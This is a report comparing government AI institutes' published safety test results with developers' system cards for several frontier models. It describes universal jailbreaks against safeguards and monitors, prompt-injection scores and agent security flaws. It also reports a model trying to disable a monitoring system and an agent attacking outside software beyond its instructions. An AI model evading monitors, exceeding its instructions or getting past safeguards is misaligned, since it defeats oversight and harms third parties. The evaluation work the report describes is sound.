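# Government AI institutes' published test results compared with developers' system cards

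## Who tests frontier models and where the results are published

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that build them test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and publish the results in a document that most of them call a system card. Since 2024 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also tested these models, often before their public release. Their findings may appear in the developer's system card, in the institute's own publication, or in both, and some are not published.

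Governments set up AI institutes largely to check the companies' work. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Comparing the institutes' publications with the system cards shows how far that has changed.

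### The two institutes

The British institute, a directorate of the science department, opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit. It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its early work covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, AI systems that act on their own, effects on society, and the strength of safeguards, meaning the refusals, automatic filters and account controls that limit what users can get from a model.

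The US Commerce Department created its own AI Safety Institute in the same month, at President Joe Biden's direction, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In a statement at the time, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and said the renamed centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. It went on testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), although observers had expected it to drop safety work.

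Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lasted four days as its head in spring 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

Neither institute gives a model a pass or a fail, and the decision to release stays with the developer.

### How the institutes get access

Both institutes depend on developers' consent. The US institute signed the first formal American agreements, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes published joint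 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of that year. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and renegotiated its older agreements to fit the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

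A second American channel opened a month later. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence, provides for nondisclosure terms, and leaves officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". When the administration finished the details in August, a White House official gave no information on how agencies would report results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests,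 White House official says*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The British arrangements are formally looser. The founding document refers to sharing information "on a voluntary basis", and the institute has a testing agreement with its US counterpart and a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In practice, it had early access to most leading models until September 2026. That month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Within weeks, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US officials had examined them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked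 the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, all released on 22 September.

The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that testing of the latest models would continue. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). So when the UK institute has published nothing about a model, it may have tested the model and kept the results private, or it may never have had access to it.

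### System cards and capability thresholds

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document a developer publishes with a model to report its own safety tests and those it invited others to run. The developer writes the card, picks the tests, and decides how much space to give an outside tester's findings. A card may devote many pages to the company's own tests and one paragraph to a government institute's.

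The most important claims in a system card usually concern capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability, set in the developer's safety framework, that triggers extra safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework has levels named High and Critical. The developer uses test scores to judge whether its model has reached a threshold. If it judges that the model has not, it can release the model with ordinary protections, but otherwise it must add the extra safeguards first. An outside check matters most here because the company making the judgement would also have to add the safeguards.

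The institutes' thresholds may differ from the developers'. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, describes the institute's work on its own thresholds. Its staff wanted to attach a set of tests to each threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it. The paper also states that evaluators and companies still needed a shared standard. An institute can therefore report an alarming score without contradicting the developer's statement that the model is below the company's threshold.

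### One result, from access to publication

To test how well a new model can hack, for example, UK AISI starts preparing before the model arrives. Staff design the experiments, get them approved and draft the report, including the kind of headline statement they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers give feedback on the plans. The company and the exercise each get a code name.

The developer then gives the institute access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. According to *Early lessons*, testers want both the version that will go on sale and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. They also want to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further on particular tasks. They ask the company's own testers for technical advice and internal results, which they use for calibration. That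 help improves the tests, but it also means the institute may already know the developer's conclusions when it runs them.

The basic hacking test is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model must find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". A computer can score it. A cyber range is harder and more realistic because the model must carry out an attack of many steps across a simulated network. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a range that imitates a company network in which the designers deliberately planted no way in.

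The institute described an ideal process with three tiers of testing. The first is automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these find something worrying, testers spend another one to two weeks working by hand to draw out the model's abilities and attack its safeguards. The third tier uses full teams of experts, can last several weeks, and sometimes includes trials of whether people do better at a task with the model's help.

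The institute reports its results first to the developer, and aims to do so before release so that the company can still strengthen its safeguards. The findings also go to national security agencies and foreign partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

An institute's test results can appear in the system card, which the developer writes, or in the institute's own publication, which its staff write under their own limits. The AI Safety Institute (2024) announced that it would publish only a selection of its results, withhold proprietary and security-sensitive information, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. Results can also stay private, as they do for unreleased models. This became more widespread in the US after officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public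 reports, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

It is mostly unclear who may read a draft before publication. NIST's announcements of the 2024 and 2026 agreements mention feedback to developers and information sharing, but not a developer's right to review an institute's report or an institute's right to correct a system card. Either practice could exist under the agreements without readers of the published documents knowing.

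### Why two documents on "the same model" may not match

An institute's published results and the developer's system card may cover different versions of a model under the same name. Developers often keep training until shortly before release, so an institute with a few weeks for testing may test an early checkpoint. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the final model and are available earlier, but its staff said that how similar a proxy must be is an open scientific problem.

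Safeguards make a larger difference to results. UK AISI ran its 2026 range tests of the GPT-6 Astra models with cyber safeguards disabled, and warned that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public use. Such tests measure what the model could do for someone who got round its protections. A developer may instead report what an ordinary customer can get, so the two results can be very far apart even when both are correct.

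Testers of a model's safeguards often look for a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that gets past the safeguards on many different forbidden requests. Finding one shows that the protections have a general weakness, but a failure to find one is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on how long the testers looked and what the developer let them see.

A model's score also depends on how much effort the tester allows. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use per attempt. A model that needs 50 million tokens to finish an attack will fail every time under a limit of 10 million. Giving the model software tools, internet access or repeated attempts can also raise its score. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one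 of its cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. The institute's scores from before and after that change may not be directly comparable.

A model's failure to complete an attack in testing is weaker evidence than a success. One success under clean conditions shows that the model has the ability, while repeated failure may only mean that the tester didn't push hard enough. UK AISI's staff wrote that they were a long way from being able to claim that their methods drew out everything a determined attacker could get from a model. When a developer and an institute both report failure, they may have missed the same thing. A success that the developer's own tests missed deserves much more weight.

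Different comparison groups can also mislead readers, even when both reports are accurate. A developer may write that its new model is only slightly better than its last one, while an institute compares the same model with human experts or a competitor's model and calls it the strongest it has tested.

The last difference is between capability, which is what a model can do at its best, and propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a propensity test. The institute gave the model a simulated cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would go beyond its instructions and attack outside software that other people rely on. High scores on capture-the-flag tasks would not have shown whether it would do this. Evaluation awareness can also affect propensity tests, because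 a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use.

It is fairest to compare results only when the institute's report and the developer's system card both state the checkpoint, safeguard settings, time and token limits, and comparison group, and these roughly match. Otherwise, a reader can still compare the conclusions with care, but not the scores.

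### Five possible outcomes

Comparing an institute's publication with a system card leads to one of five outcomes. In each invented example below, the developer writes in its card that a new model cannot break into a company network without expert help.

| Outcome | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | The institute's own data support the developer's conclusion | The institute tries the model on its own simulated network, and all ten attempts stall early |
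| Adds | The institute supplies something the developer left out | The attempts fail, but the institute reports that the model stole working passwords in eight of them, which the card omits |
| Conflicts | The institute's own data point the other way | With the same checkpoint and settings, the model completes the break-in four times out of ten |
| Echoes | The institute only restates the developer's conclusion | The institute posts a notice that it tested the model and repeats the card's conclusion, with no figures |
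| Developer only | The institute has published nothing itself | The card has a paragraph on the institute's tests, and the institute never publishes its own account |

One publication can have more than one outcome, for instance when an institute agrees with the developer on biology but disagrees on hacking. A conflict also requires both parties to be describing the same thing. If the institute's break-ins had happened with safeguards off, and the developer's sentence had been about the product its customers use, the institute would have added to the system card without contradicting it.

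## Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1 in 2024

In late 2024 the public could for the first time read both a developer's safety document and a government report on the same new model. This happened with two models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each developer mentioned the government tests in one sentence without giving results, and the British and American institutes published their findings after each model went on sale. The two institutes and Singapore's also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that autumn, but NIST described that as a pilot meant to teach them how to run tests jointly.

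### The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The June model came out on 20 June 2024, and an upgrade, the October model, came out on 22 October.

UK AISI tested the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Anthropic wrote in a short addendum to its Claude 3 model card that the institute had tested a near-final version and shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, later renamed CAISI), but Anthropic did not disclose the results. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that UK AISI had received only limited access, and pointed out that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

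UK AISI does not appear to have published a report on the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the outcome is "developer only". Its first published results, announced in its *Fourth progress report*, came from April 2024 tests of models that were already public. In a review of its first year, the institute counted its "several pre-deployment tests" separately from the four models whose results it had reported.

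The institutes scored the June model as a comparison when they tested the October model, and published the scores in November, five months after the June model's release. The scores are for the version that customers were using, which may have differed from the one UK AISI examined before the release.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, released with the October model, has one sentence on government testing, which states that US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested the model before deployment. The sentence appears in both the introduction and the safety section, but neither gives results. The addendum also mentions an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, without giving its findings.

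Anthropic concluded that the October model did not need the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the next level up in its safety framework. The company reported stronger abilities in every risk area it tested but published no scores from its biology or hacking tests.

On 19 November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a 47-page technical report on the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared the model with the June version, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and in some cases human experts.

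| Domain | Anthropic | US AISI and UK AISI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Better than before on knowledge and skills, no scores; below ASL-3 | US: below human experts on most laboratory questions, slightly above them on DNA and protein sequences when given software tools. UK: results withheld | Adds |
| Cyber | Better at some capture-the-flag tasks, no scores; below ASL-3 | US: solved 32.5% of 40 tasks (best comparison model 35%). UK: solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks (June model 29%) | Agrees, adds |
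| Software development | Fixed 49.0% of real software bugs in a public benchmark (June model 33.4%); below ASL-3 | US: 57% on improving AI models (best comparison model 48%). UK: 66% on software engineering (June model 64%) | Agrees, adds |
| Safeguards | Harm rates similar to the June model's or slightly better; no jailbreak success rates | UK: a known attack drew out compliant answers to 77.8% of harmful requests on the first try. US: public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Adds |

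For biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research that already had a baseline from PhD-level experts. The October model scored below the experts in three of the five categories that US AISI tested, and about level with them in a fourth, reading data tables. In the fifth, 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when it could run Python code with standard bioinformatics packages. US AISI allowed this because the experts had been allowed to use software for these questions.

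Readers could not have learned this from Anthropic's card. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, treats the biology and safeguard results together as evidence of "significant shortcomings". That conclusion goes further than the biology data, because US AISI tested ordinary research skills, asked no questions about biological weapons, and did not measure whether the model would help someone succeed in a real laboratory.

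The cyber results support Anthropic's description of a modest improvement. UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 32 of them private, and had experts rate the skill each one required. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Only 14 tasks were at the "apprentice" level, which corresponds to one to three years of professional experience, so the gap between 36% and 29% is one task. US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 tasks from professional-level competitions, and any difference it found from the best comparison models was within its measurement error. No model solved any of the 16 tasks that took the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

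UK AISI's staff also gave the October model hints on tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one task, it could not write a working exploit even after they supplied the correct strategy and part of the code. That is better evidence of a limit than an unaided failure, although the exercise covered only three tasks.

On software development, the institutes' tests showed much less progress than Anthropic's. The October model beat the June model by almost 16 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, the public bug-fixing benchmark that Anthropic featured. The gain was two points on UK AISI's software engineering tasks, and US AISI found no statistically significant gain in its own test, in which a model tries to make another AI model more accurate or faster. The tasks differed, so these results do not conflict. The more relevant figure for Anthropic's threshold may be the October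 model's 5% success rate on UK AISI's long machine-learning tasks. UK AISI warned that technical faults may have caused some of the failures it recorded in this domain.

The safeguard tests added the most. UK AISI had used a publicly known method to develop a jailbreak against the June model, and it applied that jailbreak unchanged to the October model. The October model then complied with 77.8% of requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, on the first attempt and 97.8% within five. The jailbreak barely affected the quality of the model's answers, with accuracy on a hard science test at 60.6% without it and 60.1% with it. A simple attack template for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, raised compliance with malicious tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

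US AISI tried four attacks, and at least half the responses to each scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness. It graded the responses with a helpful-only version of the October model, because an ordinary model might have refused to read them. Anthropic had therefore given US AISI a version it never sold, though the technical report describes no other use of it.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop a determined person, and Anthropic had not claimed that they would. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. Anthropic's own testers covered fourteen policy areas in six languages and reported harm rates close to the June model's. The institutes also compared the two models and found that one public attack worked better on the October model and another worked worse. Anthropic did not report how often a known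 attack would succeed.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI (2024) also gave the government tests one sentence in its *o1 System Card*, writing that US AISI and UK AISI had evaluated "a version of the o1 model" and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". The card does include detailed findings from two private testers. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported that o1 tried to disable a monitoring system in 5% of tests that strongly pushed it towards a goal of its own. METR compared an early checkpoint's performance on long tasks with that of people working for two hours. OpenAI was therefore willing to publish outside results, but it did not explain in the card why it left out the governments' results.

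OpenAI rated o1 under its Preparedness Framework, which at the time had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The company could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was Medium or lower. It rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. It had given the same ratings to o1-preview, an earlier version released in September.

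US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report on o1 on 18 December. According to the institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped US AISI with the biology tests, and staff from the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests.

| Domain | OpenAI | US AISI and UK AISI | Outcome |
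|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Medium: can help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but does not enable non-experts | US: weaker than human experts in four of five categories of laboratory questions, similar in the fifth. UK: results withheld | Agrees on laboratory skills; Medium rating untested |
| Cyber | Low: solved 13% of professional-level tasks (o1-preview 16%) | US: solved 45% of 40 tasks (best comparison model 35%). UK: solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks (October Claude model 46%) | Adds |
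| Software development | Low for autonomy | US: 48% on improving AI models (best comparison model 49%). UK: 50% on software engineering (October Claude model 67%) | Agrees |
| Safeguards | 6% of attempts to get harmful text succeeded in an outside contest (GPT-4o about 3.5%) | Not tested | Developer only |

The closest thing to a repeated experiment was in biology, where OpenAI and US AISI both used ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about finding and fixing mistakes in laboratory procedures. US AISI asked them as multiple-choice questions. OpenAI rewrote them so the model had to write its own answers, and also gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs for comparison. On both versions, o1 did worse than the human experts.

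US AISI found that o1's scores depended heavily on the test set-up. With software tools, it came close to expert level on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched the experts on DNA cloning questions when US AISI took its most common answer from 20 attempts. Its scores mostly fell when US AISI removed the multiple-choice options from 200 sequence questions.

OpenAI's Medium rating depended on its biologists' comparisons of answers to questions about creating biological threats. They judged a version of o1 without safety training more accurate than human experts 75% of the time. US AISI asked no questions of that kind, so OpenAI's system card was more alarming about biology than anything the institutes published. UK AISI again withheld its biology results.

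The cyber results come closest to conflicting. OpenAI wrote that o1 performed about as well as o1-preview or worse. US AISI found that o1 solved every Cybench task that any of the comparison models solved, including o1-preview, plus three more, all in cryptography. They used different tasks and different versions of o1. OpenAI tested a near-final model with its safety training, while the institutes tested an early version without the full set of safeguards. OpenAI also allowed 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, whereas US AISI allowed 100 messages and noted that o1 kept solving tasks after the other models had levelled off. The uncertainty ranges for o1 and o1-preview also overlap.

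For these reasons, "adds" is a fairer verdict than "conflicts". US AISI's results also give some support to the Low rating, because o1 failed all 16 tasks that took the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. UK AISI's tests put o1 behind the October Claude model, although the technical report gives two figures for it at apprentice level. The report's summary gives 46%, while its results section and the official web summary give 36%.

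In software development, o1 was about level with the comparison models or behind them, which fits OpenAI's Low rating for autonomy. The institutes had got past Claude's safeguards a month earlier, but they published no test of o1's. They gave no reason, though testing a version that lacked some of its safeguards would have revealed little about the product. That left OpenAI's own evidence, which included a public contest run with the security company Gray Swan, where attempts to get harmful text succeeded somewhat more often with o1 than with GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed this to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals.

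### How much the joint reports could confirm

The institutes compared each model with models already available, and sometimes with human experts, while Anthropic and OpenAI assessed whether a model had reached a fixed level of danger. The institutes did not test whether either developer had put its model on the right side of a threshold. A new model could match existing models and still be over the threshold if they were over it too. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. Where the outcome is "agrees", the institutes' scores were low enough to fit the developer's rating, but nobody outside the company had checked the rating itself.

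Limited testing time weakens that agreement. Neither report gives the number of days the testers had. The institutes expected users to find better ways of working with the models than the institutes had, and they spent far less on each task than a person would have cost. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. OpenAI similarly described its own tests as a lower bound on risk.

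The institutes probably underestimated o1 by more than they did the Claude model. Halving US AISI's message limit lowered the October Claude model's score by less than one percentage point, so more messages would probably not have helped it much. But o1 kept improving up to the limit. The institutes also received an early version of o1 that had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to compensate, but may not have fully succeeded. In one set of exercises with deliberately faulty tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. METR, which also tested an early checkpoint, estimated in OpenAI's card that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.

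The institutes wrote that they made no claims about other versions of o1, so their report, read strictly, does not cover the product that OpenAI sold. The Claude report is less clear about whether it covers the product. The institutes used Anthropic's product name for the model, but they also described it as a pre-deployment version and warned that an updated one might behave differently.

The October Claude model's scores also changed within a month, when the institutes retested it as a comparison for o1. Its score on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% to 46%, a change as large as the gap between it and o1. Its score on US AISI's test of improving AI models fell from 57% to 49%, after US AISI changed the number of attempts and the time limits. Small differences between a developer's score and an institute's therefore mean very little.

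The tests were also not completely independent of those the developers commissioned. UK AISI adapted just over half of its software and reasoning exercises from METR, which had also assessed both models for their developers. US AISI relied mostly on public benchmarks, whose answers may have been in the models' training data. UK AISI's private hacking tasks were a partial check on this. The October Claude model did slightly worse on them than on the public tasks, but the numbers were too small to show whether it had seen the public ones before.

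The jailbreak results are more reliable because the testers succeeded in bypassing the safeguards. The remaining doubt is whether the results apply to the released version, since Anthropic could have strengthened the safeguards after the test.

The institutes shared their initial findings with both developers before the models were released. They published their joint reports 28 days after the October Claude model's release and 13 days after o1's. Until the Claude report came out, customers using the model did not know that a jailbreak built for its predecessor had worked on it in government tests.

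## Safeguard tests of ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Claude in 2025

After the two joint reports of 2024, the public learned about institute testing mostly from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic described the 2025 tests in their system cards, in anything from a sentence to a page, and on 12 September each published a blog post about its work with CAISI and UK AISI. The institutes published short notices that referred readers to those posts.

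In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had argued that their models were not dangerous enough to need strong protections. By mid-2025 neither company would assume this about its best models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections. Both companies called this a precaution because they had no definite evidence that the models had reached these thresholds. The decision to release now depended on the safeguards, which the institutes were trying to break.

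### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web, runs code and works inside a user's accounts, on 17 July 2025. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests and could ban users who kept making them. Two automatic monitors also checked every conversation. A fast one flagged anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model judged whether the answer was safe to show. In OpenAI's own test on deliberately hard examples, the slower monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material.

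OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers the government tests in one paragraph. Both institutes attacked prototypes of the biological safeguards using questions that OpenAI supplied, so the company set the scope of the test. UK AISI had access that an ordinary attacker could not get, including the text of OpenAI's biology rules and the monitors' written reasoning. It began with o3, an older model with earlier safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent.

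OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven and would give the institute the updated system for further testing, so customers got the product before that retesting was complete. The company did not state whether the seven attacks got through every barrier or only some, or how long they took to find. It did give these details for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three weaknesses, each of which let attackers past part of the defences.

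Journalists had no institute report to consult, only OpenAI's paragraph. VentureBeat presented the findings as proof that the testing had worked. It also said UK AISI had access to the agent's own reasoning, but OpenAI had described access to the monitors' reasoning.

OpenAI included no findings from CAISI in the card. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) described two security flaws that CAISI had found. CAISI had used its early access to learn how the product was built, and then attacked the released version. Under certain circumstances, the flaws would have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but after further work it built an attack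 that succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

These flaws put customers at risk, whereas a jailbreak helps a customer harm someone else. OpenAI's July measurements did not cover them. The system card gives scores for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The agent ignored irrelevant instructions in its visual browser 95% of the time, the figure that VentureBeat cited. It resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch and send out private data, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent. OpenAI warned that these scores covered the model alone, without the surrounding protections. CAISI attacked the whole product, and its attacks succeeded despite those protections.

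OpenAI did not disclose the date of CAISI's report, how long the flaws had been in the live product, or whether it had checked if anyone else had exploited them. Companies normally fix a security flaw before describing it, so the delay in describing these flaws is defensible. But OpenAI could have published all three facts in September without helping an attacker.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. It wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that CAISI and UK AISI both had early access, CAISI under a newly signed agreement covering tests before and after release. Both institutes tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. OpenAI published no results from the ability tests or from CAISI's safeguard tests.

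OpenAI's system card reported that UK AISI's safeguards team had found several jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals without making its answers worse, although OpenAI's monitor then flagged the output. One jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. Other outside testers had also attacked the model's biological safeguards, so their results can be compared with UK AISI's.

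| Tester | Effort OpenAI reported | Result OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 19 contractors with biology PhDs | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 possible jailbreaks; 3 gave specific, usable information, which the monitor would have blocked |
| Participants on Gray Swan's testing platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports (about 1%); the monitor would have blocked 58 of 60 examples reviewed, and the other two were grading errors |
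| FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses; one possible route past the monitor, with much worse answers |
| UK AISI | Not stated | Several jailbreaks of the model; one past every layer |
| CAISI | Not stated | Not stated |

UK AISI did best. One likely reason is that, according to the card, it had the monitors' design and reasoning and the biology rules, none of which a criminal would have. The results suggest that a well-informed attacker could get through, while less informed ones mostly could not in the time they had. The size of that gap depends on how long UK AISI worked, which OpenAI left out.

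In July, OpenAI said it had patched all seven earlier attacks, but three weeks later this jailbreak got past GPT-5's safeguards. GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI reprinted July's scores for them without rerunning the tests. OpenAI did not state whether the jailbreak resembled any of the seven, but either way the patches had not blocked every attack.

According to OpenAI's September post, UK AISI began testing the biological safeguards in May and continued through both launches. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, internal guidance on biological misuse, and the ability to switch off particular protections, including the system that bans accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built custom set-ups when the results called for them. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability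 reports. Some led to engineering changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to further training of the automatic filters. OpenAI also repaired a group of faulty product settings that let harmful content pass without triggering moderation.

The "more than a dozen" reports cannot be added to the numbers in the system cards, because they cover more than universal attacks and some presumably describe the seven attacks from July or the one from August. OpenAI did not say in September whether it had finished patching the jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards.

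The September post also contains the most favourable judgement. OpenAI wrote that, in UK AISI's view, the full set of protections had become substantially stronger, and that by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This implies that UK AISI's testers could still find such attacks after three months of repairs.

In both the August card and the September post, OpenAI relied heavily on the argument that a real attacker would trigger so many warnings while developing a jailbreak that the company would ban the account before the jailbreak was finished. UK AISI tested with bans switched off, so its results could not confirm this. OpenAI had some evidence of its own. For two days before ChatGPT Agent's release, it put its hired attackers' activity through the normal enforcement process, and staff reviewed and banned every attacker who was active.

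That test supports the claim for a person working openly from one account. It supports the claim less strongly for someone who spreads the work over many accounts, a tactic that OpenAI included in its threat analysis and had measures to detect. GPT-5 raised a further difficulty because it was the first model treated as High that OpenAI sold through its API, which other companies use to build models into their products. OpenAI acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether a dangerous request comes from the company using the API or from one of that company's customers. It asked developers to attach an identifier to each user, and reserved the right to cut off developers who refused after repeated harmful requests.

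### Claude's safeguards

Anthropic wrote far less in its cards. Its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included two paragraphs on outside assessments. The US and British institutes had jointly tested Opus 4 before release for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking, and the ability to act on its own. Anthropic gave no results and did not mention any safeguard test. It added that both institutes would receive a lightly redacted copy of its report on the model's abilities, so they, unlike the public, could compare their findings with nearly all of Anthropic's reasoning.

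When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August, it wrote that it had run no new pre-deployment evaluations with government partners, because the model was only a small step up from Opus 4.

A month later, Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The post is mainly about the company's Constitutional Classifiers, automatic filters that detect and block jailbreaks. It says each institute had evaluated several versions of the filters "on models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 prior to deployment". This seems to conflict with the August statement. Both could be true if the institutes attacked the filters without assessing the new model's abilities, which the August card discusses. But a reader of that card would have concluded that no government tester had been involved with Opus 4.1 before its release.

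Anthropic gave the testers about as much access as OpenAI did. It provided early versions of the filters, models with protections ranging from none to full, descriptions of how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses, and the detailed rules on which requests were forbidden. The testers could also see the filters' scores during testing, so they could judge how close an attack was to succeeding. At critical times the teams were in contact daily.

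Anthropic described five types of weakness that the testers had found, and three of the five involved universal jailbreaks.

- Testers got past early filters entirely with one group of attacks. Anthropic reported that it had patched these.
- One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single attack.
- Requests that the testers had disguised got past the filters. Anthropic improved its detection.
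- Further universal jailbreaks, which the testers had tailored to Anthropic's defences, led to changes in the filters.
- The testers had recently built an automated system that produced another effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic was using it to improve the safeguards, and did not write that it had closed the gap.

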